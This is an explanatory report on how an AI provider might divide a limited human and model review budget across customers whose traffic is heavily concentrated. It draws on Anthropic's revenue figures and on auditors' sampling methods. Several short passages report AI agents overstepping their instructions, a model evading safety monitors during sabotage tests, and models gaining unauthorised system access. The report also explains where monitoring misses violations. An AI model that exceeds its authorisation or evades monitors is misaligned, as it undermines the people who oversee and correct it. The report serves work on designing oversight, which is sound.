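# Dividing an AI provider's oversight budget when a few automated customers send most of the traffic

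## What providers monitor and why concentrated traffic makes it harder

An AI provider is a company that runs an AI model and sells access to it. People use the model through a chat window. Businesses mostly connect their own software to it through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send the model requests and receive its responses. The provider charges for each token, a word or piece of a word, that the model reads or writes. It also publishes rules for using the model and monitors traffic for violations.

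Automatic checks cost little enough to run on all traffic, but people or expensive models can closely read only a small part of it. The provider therefore has a review budget, the number of sessions it can examine closely in a given period, and must decide whose sessions to review. That decision is harder because a few customers send most of the traffic, a pattern statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution.

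Much of this concentration comes from agents. An agent is a model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command, the surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses again until it finishes the task. A session is one connected run of requests and responses, such as an agent's work on one task or a person's conversation with a chatbot. A person has to think of a question, type it and read the answer, and might open ten sessions a week. Software can open sessions day and night, many at a time. If an online marketplace has a model check each new listing in a separate session, 30 million listings a week would produce as many sessions as three million people.

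Agents also use the model heavily within each session. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the programmer Willison (2026) calculated that a month of personal use of two coding agents, not running around the clock, would have cost about $2,180 at API prices, compared with $200 for the subscriptions. Some of the largest automated customers (customers whose requests come mostly from software or agents) are intermediaries, such as coding tools, that give their own users access to the model.

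### Misuse, and agents that exceed their instructions

Providers monitor this traffic for misuse by people, such as fraud, spam or writing malware, and for agents that do things nobody authorised, without any malicious person involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), written before the release of a model with strong hacking abilities, treats these as separate routes to serious harm and calls for safeguards against each.

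A fraudster's requests often reveal their purpose, but when an agent oversteps, the requests may be entirely innocent. The violation is in the difference between what the customer asked for and what the agent did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model used inside the company that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but also published them on GitHub, a public site for code. Each step in such a run can look acceptable even when the whole sequence produces a result the user would never have approved.

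The remedies differ too. Closing the account makes sense for a fraudster, but a company whose agent has deleted the wrong database needs the task stopped and an explanation of what happened. With Astra, a person using ChatGPT may be able to review a suspicious action before the work continues, while on the API the task stops. An automated customer often has nobody available to review the action, so a false alarm there ends the whole task.

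The two can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that thieves sometimes steal a respectable company's credentials and send their own requests through its account. The misuse then looks at first like odd behaviour by a good customer.

### The layers of oversight

Screening is the cheapest layer and the only one that routinely covers every session. The provider runs classifiers, which are models trained to recognise particular kinds of violation, on requests and responses as they pass through. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several running at once, each for a different harm. When one flags a possible violation, the company can add instructions that steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the model from answering.

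The classifier that needs the least computation is a linear probe. It multiplies numbers from the model's internal computation by learned weights and adds the results to get a score. Since the model has to compute those numbers anyway, the probe adds very little work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) puts the addition at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model itself needs about 54 billion operations per token, two for each of its 27 billion parameters. A separate small model that reads the text needs more computation than a probe. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, estimate that their chip design would return such a model's result in a millisecond or less, but nobody has manufactured the chip yet.

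Providers can also combine cheap and expensive checks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a method that sets two thresholds on a probe's score. The provider sends cases that score between the thresholds to a more expensive language model and accepts the probe's result for the rest. The provider can control its spending by moving the thresholds.

A classifier can be very good at judging individual interactions and still miss a lot, because it reduces each one to a number and detects only the harms it was trained on. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks the model to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and a single click looks the same in both cases.

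Cross-session detection looks for patterns that appear only when many sessions or accounts are compared. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets past the model's refusals. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists this technique, along with espionage and data extortion campaigns, as a reason to keep prompts long enough to compare them. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, scores customers on how often harmful content appears in their traffic, how severe it is, and signs of intent such as repeated jailbreak attempts.

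This layer depends on stored material and a baseline of the customer's normal activity. Anthropic, for example, compares unusual spikes in an account's activity with typical usage. Misuse is harder to spot this way in a large account. Five hundred sessions from a stolen credential would stand out in an account that normally sends ten a week, but they would be only 0.005% of the traffic in an account that sends ten million. If a provider scores customers by their raw count of alerts, its largest customers will rank highest. Dividing by volume corrects for this but makes a small attack inside a large account even harder to notice.

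In close review, a capable model reads a whole session, including the instructions, the actions, their results and any reasoning the agent wrote down. This is the first layer that can judge whether a series of harmless-looking steps adds up to something the customer forbade. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a system for the company's own training and testing. Detectors run on every token and pass suspicious cases to a series of automated investigators, each using more computing power than the last. OpenAI estimates that the whole system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If the detectors resemble the probes above, the investigators must account for nearly all of that.

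A reviewing model cannot determine whether a security tester has the owner's permission unless the session contains some sign of it, and a capable agent may be able to mislead the reviewer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage. Those tests were deliberately adversarial, and in OpenAI's other evaluations the model broke restrictions less often than its predecessor.

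Human review comes next, for cases that automated review cannot settle. Microsoft brings in an employee when the automated result is too uncertain, and warns that detection may be less accurate for customers who have opted out of human review. Anthropic likewise values human review for confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Because this access is sensitive, Anthropic lets only a small set of approved reviewers read retained conversations, and records each occasion in a log they cannot alter. People can weigh context that a model lacks, but they mostly read what automated screening has flagged. Sumers and colleagues consider human reading of unflagged traffic impractical at this scale and a privacy concern. A violation that screening misses will therefore usually stay hidden unless the provider sets aside some reviews for randomly chosen sessions.

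The last step is to warn, suspend or ban the account. The provider learns nothing new from this step except through appeals. From January to June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. A little over a tenth of appeals succeeded, so some bans were wrong, but these figures don't give an overall error rate because most banned users never appealed. A provider can ban millions of small accounts, but banning a very large customer also cuts off everyone who depends on that customer's service and loses the provider income. Microsoft normally notifies a customer by email and lets it explain or fix the problem, unless the abuse is severe or recurring.

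Some contracts remove much of the material these layers work on. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider agrees not to store a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. But Anthropic still keeps its classifiers' results, as well as content it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse, and OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that a person can check them.

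Screening still works under zero data retention (ZDR) because it happens while the model is handling the request, but cross-session detection and later human review lose the stored data they rely on. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the ZDR-compatible systems the company had in place by August 2026 judged each interaction separately. Both companies spent that summer in dispute or negotiation with business customers over what should replace the lost checks. ZDR is open only to customers the provider approves, mostly businesses, so the loss of monitoring probably affects large accounts more than small ones.

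### An invented provider

Suppose a provider handles 100 million sessions a week and can closely review 10,000 of them, or one in ten thousand. Its customers fall into three strata, which are groups the provider samples separately. All the numbers in this example are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Stratum | Customers | Sessions per customer per week | Total sessions per week | Violation rate | Violations per week |
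|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | 5 | 10 million | 50 million | 0.01% | 5,000 |
| Middling | 1,000 | 40,000 | 40 million | 0.1% | 40,000 |
| Small | 1 million | 10 | 10 million | 1% | 100,000 |
| All | 1,001,005 | | 100 million | 0.145% | 145,000 |

Each giant sends as much traffic as all one million small customers combined. The violation rate, the share of sessions that break the rules, is assumed to be lower for larger customers. This is a guess, based on the idea that large companies have contracts to protect and staff who watch over their systems, while anyone can open a small account and abandon it. It could easily be wrong for a giant that serves as an intermediary for many unknown users.

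If the provider picked its 10,000 sessions at random, about 5,000 would come from the giants, and those would contain half a violation on average. The other 5,000 would contain about 14, so reviewers would find only 14 or 15 violations in a week's work.

Screening sessions with classifiers before review helps a lot, but it helps less with the largest customers. Suppose the classifiers catch every violation and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless sessions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested classifiers set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, so that rate is realistic for a narrow range of harms, though perfect detection is optimistic. The provider then gets about 245,000 alerts a week and can review 4% of them. Precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be real violations, is 91% for small customers, 50% for medium-sized ones and only 9% for the largest. The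 classifiers are equally accurate for all three groups, but the largest customers send so many harmless sessions that false alarms far outnumber their 5,000 real violations.

### Rate, number and harm

How the provider should divide the 10,000 reviews depends on what it wants to control, such as the rate of violations, their number, or the harm they do.

To control the violation rate, the provider has to measure it in each stratum and notice when it rises. This requires random samples large enough to contain some violations. A thousand reviews of small customers' sessions would find about ten violations, but finding ten among the giants would take 100,000 reviews, the entire budget for ten weeks. To estimate every stratum's rate with the same relative precision, the provider must therefore use most of its reviews on the giants, where violations are rarest.

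The goal of reducing violations favors the opposite allocation. Ten thousand random reviews of each group would find about 100 violations among the small customers, 10 among the middling ones and one among the giants. If reviewers work from alerts, the same number of reviews would find roughly 9,100, 5,000 and 900. This order can reverse once the provider acts on what it finds. Closing a small account ends at most ten bad sessions a week. The average giant has a thousand violations a week, and if they all come from one badly written instruction to one agent, a single correction would end them all.

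Harm is harder to count, because a spam advertisement and a break-in at a hospital each count as one violation. Very rare events can matter most. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. A random sample of 10,000 of those runs would have had about a one-in-five chance of including any of the three. The runs were tests of hacking ability, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards and that a contractor had misconfigured the environment. The frequency therefore cannot be applied to ordinary customers.

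For the invented provider, a random review of a giant's session is a hundred times less likely to find a violation than a random review of a small customer's. It uncovers as much harm on average only if the giant's violations are, on average, a hundred times as damaging. For reviews that start from alerts, they would need to be about ten times as damaging. Differences that large could exist if the giant's agents can move money or change a hospital's records, but are unlikely if they sort product photographs. A provider that cares most about harm would therefore divide its budget largely by what each customer's agents can access, which traffic volume indicates only roughly at best.

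## How concentrated Anthropic's revenue is and what enforcement costs it

AI providers seldom disclose how their sales divide among customers. The best public measurement is in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26 for a planned public share sale. A week later, Anthropic filed an amended version, *S-1/A-1*, with unaudited accounts for the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, compared the two filings and found the same customer counts in both.

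Two customers brought in nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of almost $4.6 billion, according to a Reuters report on a draft of its prospectus, relayed by Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, gives the share as 12% each, or about $550 million apiece. The draft didn't name the customers. Some investors guessed that they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* presents this as fact.

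Anthropic relied less on any single customer in 2026. In the first nine months of the year, no customer accounted for more than 10% of its revenue, and the five largest together accounted for about 25%, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. Fried (2026) also reports the 25% figure in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*.

In the twelve months to September 30, 2026, more than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000. Sacra puts their combined spending at $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, with about 40 million smaller customers paying the rest. This matches the company's accounts, in which revenue for the last quarter of 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 adds up to about $35.3 billion. The large customers paid about $2.2 million each on average, and the smaller ones about $230, slightly less than a year of Claude Pro, a $20-a-month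 personal subscription.

The five largest customers pull the $2.2 million average up a long way. If their share was also about 25% over the full twelve months, revenue divides roughly like this:

| Group | Customers | Share of revenue | Average per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest | 5 | 25% | $1.8 billion |
| Others paying $100,000 or more | 11,900 | 49% | $1.5 million |
| Everyone else | 40 million | 26% | $230 |

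Even in the second group, most customers pay far less than the average. Rijo reports that more than 1,900 customers paid over $1 million and about 250 paid over $10 million, so roughly 10,000 of the 11,900 paid less than $1 million. Each time the spending threshold rises tenfold, the number of customers above it falls only six- to eightfold, so the higher spending bands tend to bring in more money than the lower ones.

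Statisticians call this pattern a power law. The number of customers paying more than an amount x is proportional to x^−α, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. For Anthropic, α is about 0.80 between $100,000 and $1 million and about 0.88 between $1 million and $10 million. When α is below 1, the few largest customers account for a substantial share of total revenue however many customers there are. The counts also show no obvious gap between mid-sized and very large customers, so a provider that wants to sample the two groups separately has to choose a cutoff.

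### Whether concentration is rising

The top five customers' share of revenue seems to be falling. According to Sacra, customers outside the top five brought in 79% of third-quarter revenue, which leaves 21% for the top five. Their share over the first nine months was 25%, so it must have been about 29% in the first half of the year.

Discounts could explain part of the fall, because a customer that negotiates a lower price can pay less for the same traffic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic offers cheaper tokens to businesses that commit to a minimum spend over several years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that new model prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. But even if all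 $600 million had come off the bills of the top five customers, adding it back would raise their third-quarter share only to about 24%. So the rest of Anthropic's business probably did grow faster than its five largest accounts.

Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bill payments, found no such decline. For OpenAI and Anthropic alike, its data show 80% of enterprise revenue coming from the top 1% of customers, and PYMNTS reports that this share has held steady. Both findings can be right, because the top five customers could lose share to the next few hundred without changing the share of the top 1% as a whole.

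Ramp and Anthropic also count different populations. Ramp presumably sees only businesses that pay through its service, and it may record a company that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud as a customer of Amazon. Anthropic's count includes some 40 million small customers, many of them probably individuals with a subscription. The 11,900 customers that bring in 74% of revenue are 0.03% of that population, far fewer than the 400,000 that would make up 1%.

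OpenAI has published customer counts by tokens, which are closer to traffic than dollars are. More than 9,000 organisations have each put over 10 billion tokens through its API, and nearly 200 have passed 1 trillion. OpenAI gives no total, so nobody can work out what share of tokens the 200 account for. Raising the threshold a hundredfold leaves about one in 45 of these OpenAI customers, which is similar to Anthropic, where going from $100,000 to $10 million leaves about one in 48.

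### From revenue to traffic

A provider samples sessions, and what a customer pays is only a rough guide to how many it sends, partly because token prices vary. Sacra lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and the more capable Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50. It also describes a biology project in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours. At those prices, 210 million tokens would cost $420 if they were all input to Sonnet and $10,500 if they were all output from Fable. Anthropic also discounts input that a customer reuses and batches of work that can wait.

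Customers on flat-rate subscriptions, which brought in 21% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, can send a lot of traffic while paying little. Willison, for example, paid less than a tenth of what the same use would have cost at API prices. Most subscribers must use far less than Willison did, or Anthropic would lose too much money on the plans to keep selling them, but nobody outside the company knows the average use.

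Nearly half of first-half revenue came through online marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run for their cloud customers, according to Fried. If Anthropic counted each marketplace as one customer, at least one would almost certainly have passed 10% of revenue, so it must be counting the businesses that buy there. Some of those businesses have many users of their own, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to those users too. One customer in the count can therefore represent a single programmer or everyone who uses a popular coding tool.

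Estimates of a customer's normal traffic also go out of date quickly. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which by the usual definition means that customers who were already buying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. A monitor that looks for unusual growth in an account would raise alarms across this customer base.

With those reservations, suppose that traffic followed revenue. A random sample of 10,000 sessions would then include about 2,500 from the five largest customers, 4,900 from the other large ones and 2,600 from the small ones. Each of the five largest would get around 500 reviews, while the small ones would get one review for every 15,000 customers.

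### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

Anthropic estimates that customers it identified as breaking its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) explains that the company recorded this revenue for services it provided before it restricted or closed the accounts. Anthropic expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September and expects the share to shrink. It told investors that the estimate may change as it discovers violations it had missed, and that some offenders may return through replacement accounts.

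The estimate is not a violation rate, because it apparently includes everything an offending customer paid, even for harmless sessions, which overstates the problem. It also leaves out customers whose violations Anthropic never noticed. A breach of commercial terms need not involve harmful content, either. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of the 5% to 7% to distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of queries and trains another model on the answers. If they are right, many of the offending sessions would look harmless to a reviewer who read them one at a time.

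We also can't tell from the estimate how big the offenders were. That much revenue in a year could come from roughly seven to ten million average small customers or from about 760 to 1,060 average customers in the $100,000-and-over group. A provider needs cheap automatic detection to deal with millions of small offenders, but it could afford to have people examine every account if it faced a thousand large ones.

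The number of banned accounts doesn't necessarily point to the small customers. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many. Revenue grew almost fivefold between those periods, so part of the increase may reflect a bigger business. The rest could come from better detection, or from the same offenders opening a new account after each ban.

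These counts are a poor measure of how much traffic Anthropic polices. The 11.4 million bans equal more than a quarter of its roughly 40 million small customers. Anthropic is unlikely to have expelled that many paying customers in six months, so a large share of the banned accounts were probably free or newly opened and had sent very little traffic. For the invented provider above, banning 100,000 small accounts would remove a tenth as much traffic as one giant sends, while correcting a giant's faulty agent would add nothing to the count. An outsider would need to know how many sessions Anthropic reviewed from each group to judge how closely it watches them, and its published enforcement figures do not include that.

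### Whether large customers get easier treatment

A provider has a financial reason to enforce its rules less strictly against customers it cannot afford to lose. Banning an average small customer costs Anthropic about $230 a year. Its five largest customers each brought in an average of about $710 million in the third quarter, when the company made an operating loss of $567 million. Losing an account of that size, with no saving in costs, would have more than doubled the loss.

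The contracts give large customers leverage. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers with no long-term commitment, and Kahn reports that customers can often cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's own obligations are much harder to escape. It has signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of that is due within a year. By comparison, customers have contracted for $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than Anthropic earned in the third quarter.

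Some customers can also move their traffic easily. 程 points out that Cursor and GitHub Copilot already offer their users models from several companies. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. This shows that a business customer with a grievance can switch providers, although the dispute was unrelated to enforcement.

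Anthropic has been short of computing power, so it is under less pressure to be lenient with large customers than its revenue figures suggest. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on capacity under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than capacity it books years ahead. If it had dropped a large customer, it could have rented less of this capacity or sold it to someone else. The temptation to be lenient should therefore be greatest when demand is weak and Anthropic has already committed to pay for machines that would sit idle without the customer.

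Anthropic has accepted some losses. It told investors that stricter enforcement may reduce revenue and slow growth, but that warning is weak evidence by itself because companies list many risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits. It also expanded enforcement shortly before a share sale, which is better evidence because that is an awkward time to give up revenue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also counts trouble over data retention among the reasons for a slow third quarter.

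This evidence doesn't show how Anthropic treats its largest customers, because Anthropic hasn't broken down either the total number of bans or the 5% to 7% range by customer size. A company that was strict with millions of small accounts but lenient with five large ones would report much the same figures as one that was strict with everyone.

The usual reply to the worry about leniency is that a scandal at a large account can cost more than the account brings in, because the damage can spread to the whole business. Anthropic warns investors that catastrophic liabilities could exceed its insurance, and that harmful behaviour by its models could bring regulatory restrictions. In June 2026, during a standoff between Anthropic and the US government, Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar government order.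 The article was not about misuse by a customer, but it gives an idea of how much revenue such an order could threaten. Anthropic earned about $184 million a day in the third quarter, so an order that halted all its sales for four days would cost about as much as an average top-five customer brings in over three months.

Whether the reply holds depends on how likely the scandal is. Suppose Anthropic suspects serious misuse in a top-five account, and suspending the account for a month would cost it $240 million in revenue. With a 1% chance of a scandal that suspension would avert, suspension pays for itself only if the scandal would cost more than $24 billion, which is well over a quarter's revenue. At a 20% chance, the threshold falls to $1.2 billion. A manager who has weak evidence and is concerned about revenue will not suspend the account.

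Close review gives a provider stronger evidence, and reading a few thousand more sessions costs very little compared with a wrongful suspension or a scandal. Financial considerations alone can therefore favour examining the largest customers closely, even while they discourage suspending them. Some managers may still, less creditably, prefer to avoid close review, because a confirmed violation would force the provider either to risk the revenue or to knowingly keep serving the customer.

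## How financial auditors sample accounts dominated by a few large items

Financial auditors have long divided a small number of close examinations between large and small items. A company's ledger, its list of recorded transactions and balances, can have millions of entries, with a few contracts or buildings making up most of the value. The auditor has to judge whether the ledger as a whole is free of serious misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Checking an entry properly means finding the invoice, contract or delivery record behind it, which takes too long to do for every entry.

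Auditors treat the largest entries separately. Under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for public companies from the US audit regulator (PCAOB), an auditor sets a tolerable misstatement, which is the largest total error an account could contain without making the financial statements misleading. Any entry that could contain an error that large by itself is a candidate for individual examination, and the auditor samples from the rest. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which US government auditors use, gives the example of checking every inventory item recorded at more than $10 million, sampling the others, and combining the results.

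### Selecting entries from a small ledger

Auditors usually sample the remaining entries with monetary-unit sampling. They pick individual dollars at random and examine the entries that contain them. Since every dollar has the same chance of selection, a $60,000 entry is twelve times as likely to be picked as a $5,000 one. Statisticians call this sampling with probability proportional to size.

The European Commission's *Guidance on sampling methods for audit authorities* (2017) sets out the procedure for auditors of EU spending. In a hypothetical example, a ledger has twelve entries worth $1 million in total, and the auditor has time to examine five.

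The auditor first divides the total value by the number of examinations, which gives a cut-off of $200,000. Entry A, at $420,000, is above it, so the auditor is certain to examine A. That leaves $580,000 and four examinations, and the cut-off falls to $145,000. Entry B, at $190,000, is now above the cut-off, so the auditor will examine it too. The other ten entries add up to $390,000, with three examinations left, so the cut-off falls again to $130,000. No remaining entry is larger than that, so the recalculation stops and $130,000 becomes the sampling interval.

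The auditor then shuffles the ten entries, keeps a running total of their value, and draws a random starting point between 1 and 130,000, in this case 52,000. Adding the interval of 130,000 twice gives 182,000 and 312,000. The auditor examines the entries where the running total first reaches each of these three amounts.

| Entry | Recorded value | Running total | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | $50,000 | $50,000 | |
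| K | $8,000 | $58,000 | Yes (dollar 52,000) |
| C | $90,000 | $148,000 | |
| I | $20,000 | $168,000 | |
| E | $60,000 | $228,000 | Yes (dollar 182,000) |
| L | $5,000 | $233,000 | |
| D | $75,000 | $308,000 | |
| H | $30,000 | $338,000 | Yes (dollar 312,000) |
| J | $12,000 | $350,000 | |
| G | $40,000 | $390,000 | |

An entry's chance of selection is its value divided by the interval, so E had a 46% chance and K only 6%. The five examinations cover 71% of the ledger's value.

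The auditor has to treat errors in the two groups differently. Suppose H was recorded at $30,000 but should have been $27,000, an overstatement of 10%. H represents a $130,000 interval of the ledger, so the auditor applies the 10% to the whole interval and records an error of $13,000. The same $3,000 error in entry A would count as $3,000, because A represents only itself. In an example from GAO's manual with a $300,000 interval, a $50,000 error in a $500,000 item counts as $50,000, while a $100 error in a $1,000 item counts as $30,000.

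Twelve entries are too few for a useful margin of error. In the European Commission's full-size example, 3,852 projects have claimed €4.2 billion and the auditor examines 77 of them. The auditor checks all eight projects above the cut-off, which account for 19% of the money, and draws the other 69 from the rest. From these, the auditor projects a total error of €62 million, which is below the €84 million (2% of spending) that EU rules tolerate. But the margin of error is €61 million, so the true error could be as high as €123 million, and the audit is inconclusive.

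### Applying the method to the invented provider

If the invented provider samples sessions the way an auditor samples dollars, its 100 million weekly sessions and 10,000 reviews give a sampling interval of 10,000 sessions. Each giant, with ten million sessions, gets 1,000 reviews, and each middling customer, with 40,000, gets four. A small customer with ten sessions has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a review. A simple random sample of all sessions would give each customer the same number of reviews on average.

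All the giants and middling customers are above the sampling interval, so an auditor would examine each of them in full. The provider can't do this, because reading one week of one giant's traffic would use up 1,000 weeks (about 19 years) of the provider's review budget.

EU auditors have a similar problem when one project contains thousands of invoices. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023) requires auditors who use monetary-unit sampling to include every project larger than the sampling interval, but lets them check a random sample of each project's invoices and extrapolate the result to the whole project. Sampling in two stages usually makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because items from the same source tend to resemble each other. The European Court of Auditors' *Assurance model* adds 20% to the sample size when auditors sample this way. For the AI provider, the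 equivalent is to review every large customer each week but read only a sample of that customer's sessions.

### What a run of clean reviews shows

Most samples from a well-behaved customer will contain no violations, so violations could be either absent or uncommon. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when nobody in a small trial suffers a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives an exact upper limit on the side effect's true rate in this case.

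Suppose a share p of a customer's sessions break the rules. A randomly chosen session is clean with probability 1 − p, and n randomly chosen sessions are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this probability down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were any higher, a completely clean sample would turn up less than one time in twenty.

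Taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. In an example from PCAOB's standard, an auditor who tests 60 items and finds no deviations can reasonably conclude that the deviation rate is no more than 5%, which is exactly the 3/60 that the rule gives.

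For the invented provider, the bounds are loose. If it reviews a thousand of a giant's sessions and finds no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.3%, or 30,000 of the giant's ten million sessions. The average giant actually has 1,000 violations a week, so a sample of that size would contain none about nine weeks in ten. In those weeks, the provider could conclude only that there were probably fewer than 30,000 violations.

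For a medium-sized customer, the sample of four is too small for the shortcut, and the exact formula gives an upper bound on the violation rate of 53%, or about 21,000 of its 40,000 sessions. If half of a customer's sessions broke the rules, four random reviews would still find at least one violation 94% of the time. But they can't distinguish a customer with no violations from one with a thousand.

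The provider can learn more about the mid-sized customers as a group than individually. If all 4,000 of their reviews were clean, the upper bound on the group's violation rate would be 0.075%, or 30,000 violations among 40 million sessions. Adding up the 1,000 customers' separate bounds would give 21 million violations, which is far too high because each bound is calculated as if the provider knew nothing about similar customers.

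A good reason not to rank customers by their upper bounds is that every middling customer would rank above every giant simply because the provider had read less of its traffic. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that 95% bounds chosen for caution can backfire when people use them in further decisions. They recommend starting from what is already known, which they call being "candid" rather than "conservative". If the provider starts from the middling group's average violation rate of one in 1,000, and gives that as much weight as 1,000 earlier reviews, four clean reviews move its estimate for one customer to one in 1,004. That estimate is sensible for a typical customer, but it would make an unusual one look typical until reviewers found a violation.

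These bounds also assume that a reviewer recognises every violation. PCAOB's standard states that an auditor can examine every transaction and still miss a misstatement. If the provider's reviewers notice only half of the violations they read, each clean review provides half as much evidence. After a thousand clean reviews of a giant, the upper bound would then be 60,000 violations.

### Limiting the rate and limiting the number

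To show that a customer's rate is below 1%, the provider needs about 300 clean reviews, since 3/300 is 1%. The customer's size hardly matters, so 300 reviews are enough for a customer with 40,000 sessions or one with ten million. The PCAOB's standard likewise lists the number of items in the population as having "virtually no effect" in its table of factors that affect sample size, unless the population is very small.

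A limit on the number of violations requires more reviews for larger customers. A hundred violations are 0.25% of a mid-sized customer's sessions but 0.001% of a very large customer's. To show that there are no more than 100, the provider needs to review 1,200 of the mid-sized customer's sessions and 300,000 of the very large customer's, and find no violations.

| What the provider wants to show, with 95% confidence | Clean reviews of a middling customer | Clean reviews of a giant |
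|---|---|---|
| No more than 1% of sessions are violations | 300 | 300 |
| No more than 100 sessions are violations | 1,200 | 300,000 |

In both cases the second target requires the provider to read 3% of the customer's sessions, so a customer with 250 times the traffic needs 250 times as many reviews. Checking one week of sessions from all five giants would take 1.5 million reviews, which is the whole budget for almost three years.

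Auditors have the same relationship in their own formulas. In the simplest version of monetary-unit sampling in the European Commission's guidance, the sample size is:

n = (total value × reliability factor) ÷ tolerable error

The reliability factor at 95% confidence is 3.00, the same 3 as in the rule of three. If the auditor tolerates errors of up to 2% of the total, every ledger needs 150 examinations, whatever its total. If the auditor instead tolerates errors of up to €1 million, a €50 million ledger still needs 150, but a €5 billion ledger needs 15,000. Auditors can examine huge organisations with modest samples largely because they let the tolerable error grow with the organisation.

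A provider can reasonably do the same when it wants to know how carefully a customer runs its agents. A percentage is less suitable when the violations hurt outsiders, because a customer's millions of harmless sessions don't reduce the loss to someone whose bank account one of its agents has emptied.

The samples have to be larger still if the provider expects to find a few violations. The average middling customer has 40 violations a week, well below the limit of 100, but 1,200 random reviews would find at least one of them about 70% of the time. The customer would then fail the test, which requires a clean sample, even though it was within the limit. The European Commission's formula allows for this by multiplying the expected error by an expansion factor, 1.6 at 95% confidence, and subtracting the result from the tolerable error. This customer would need 40,000 × 3 ÷ (100 − 40 × 1.6),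 or about 3,300 reviews.

Auditors rarely depend on a sample alone, and the provider shouldn't either. The PCAOB's standard includes a simple model that calculates the risk of missing a serious misstatement by multiplying several risks, including the risks that the company's own controls fail, that the auditor's other tests miss the problem, and that the sample misses it. Suppose the provider accepts a 5% overall risk, doesn't rely on the customer's own controls, and believes its screening would miss a serious problem 20% of the time. It can then accept a 25% risk that its sample misses the problem, because 20% of 25% is 5%. The reliability factor falls from 3.00 to 1.39, which reduces the number of reviews required for the giant customer from 300,000 to 139,000.

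The reduction depends on the 20% being accurate, so the provider would have to measure how often screening fails. A violation subtle enough to pass the classifiers may also get past the reviewers, in which case the risks are not independent and multiplying them understates the danger. Auditors have a similar concern as they use more software to analyse clients' electronic records. In 2024 the US audit regulator amended its rules to reduce the chance that an auditor using such analysis signs a report without enough evidence (Federal Register, 2024).

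### Dividing the reviews between the strata

Cut-offs and the rule of three leave open how many reviews each group should get. Auditors often divide a sample in proportion to value, which for the provider means in proportion to traffic, as in the random sample above. The European Commission's guidance uses this as its general method but says a more tailored division can give better precision, or the same precision from a smaller sample.

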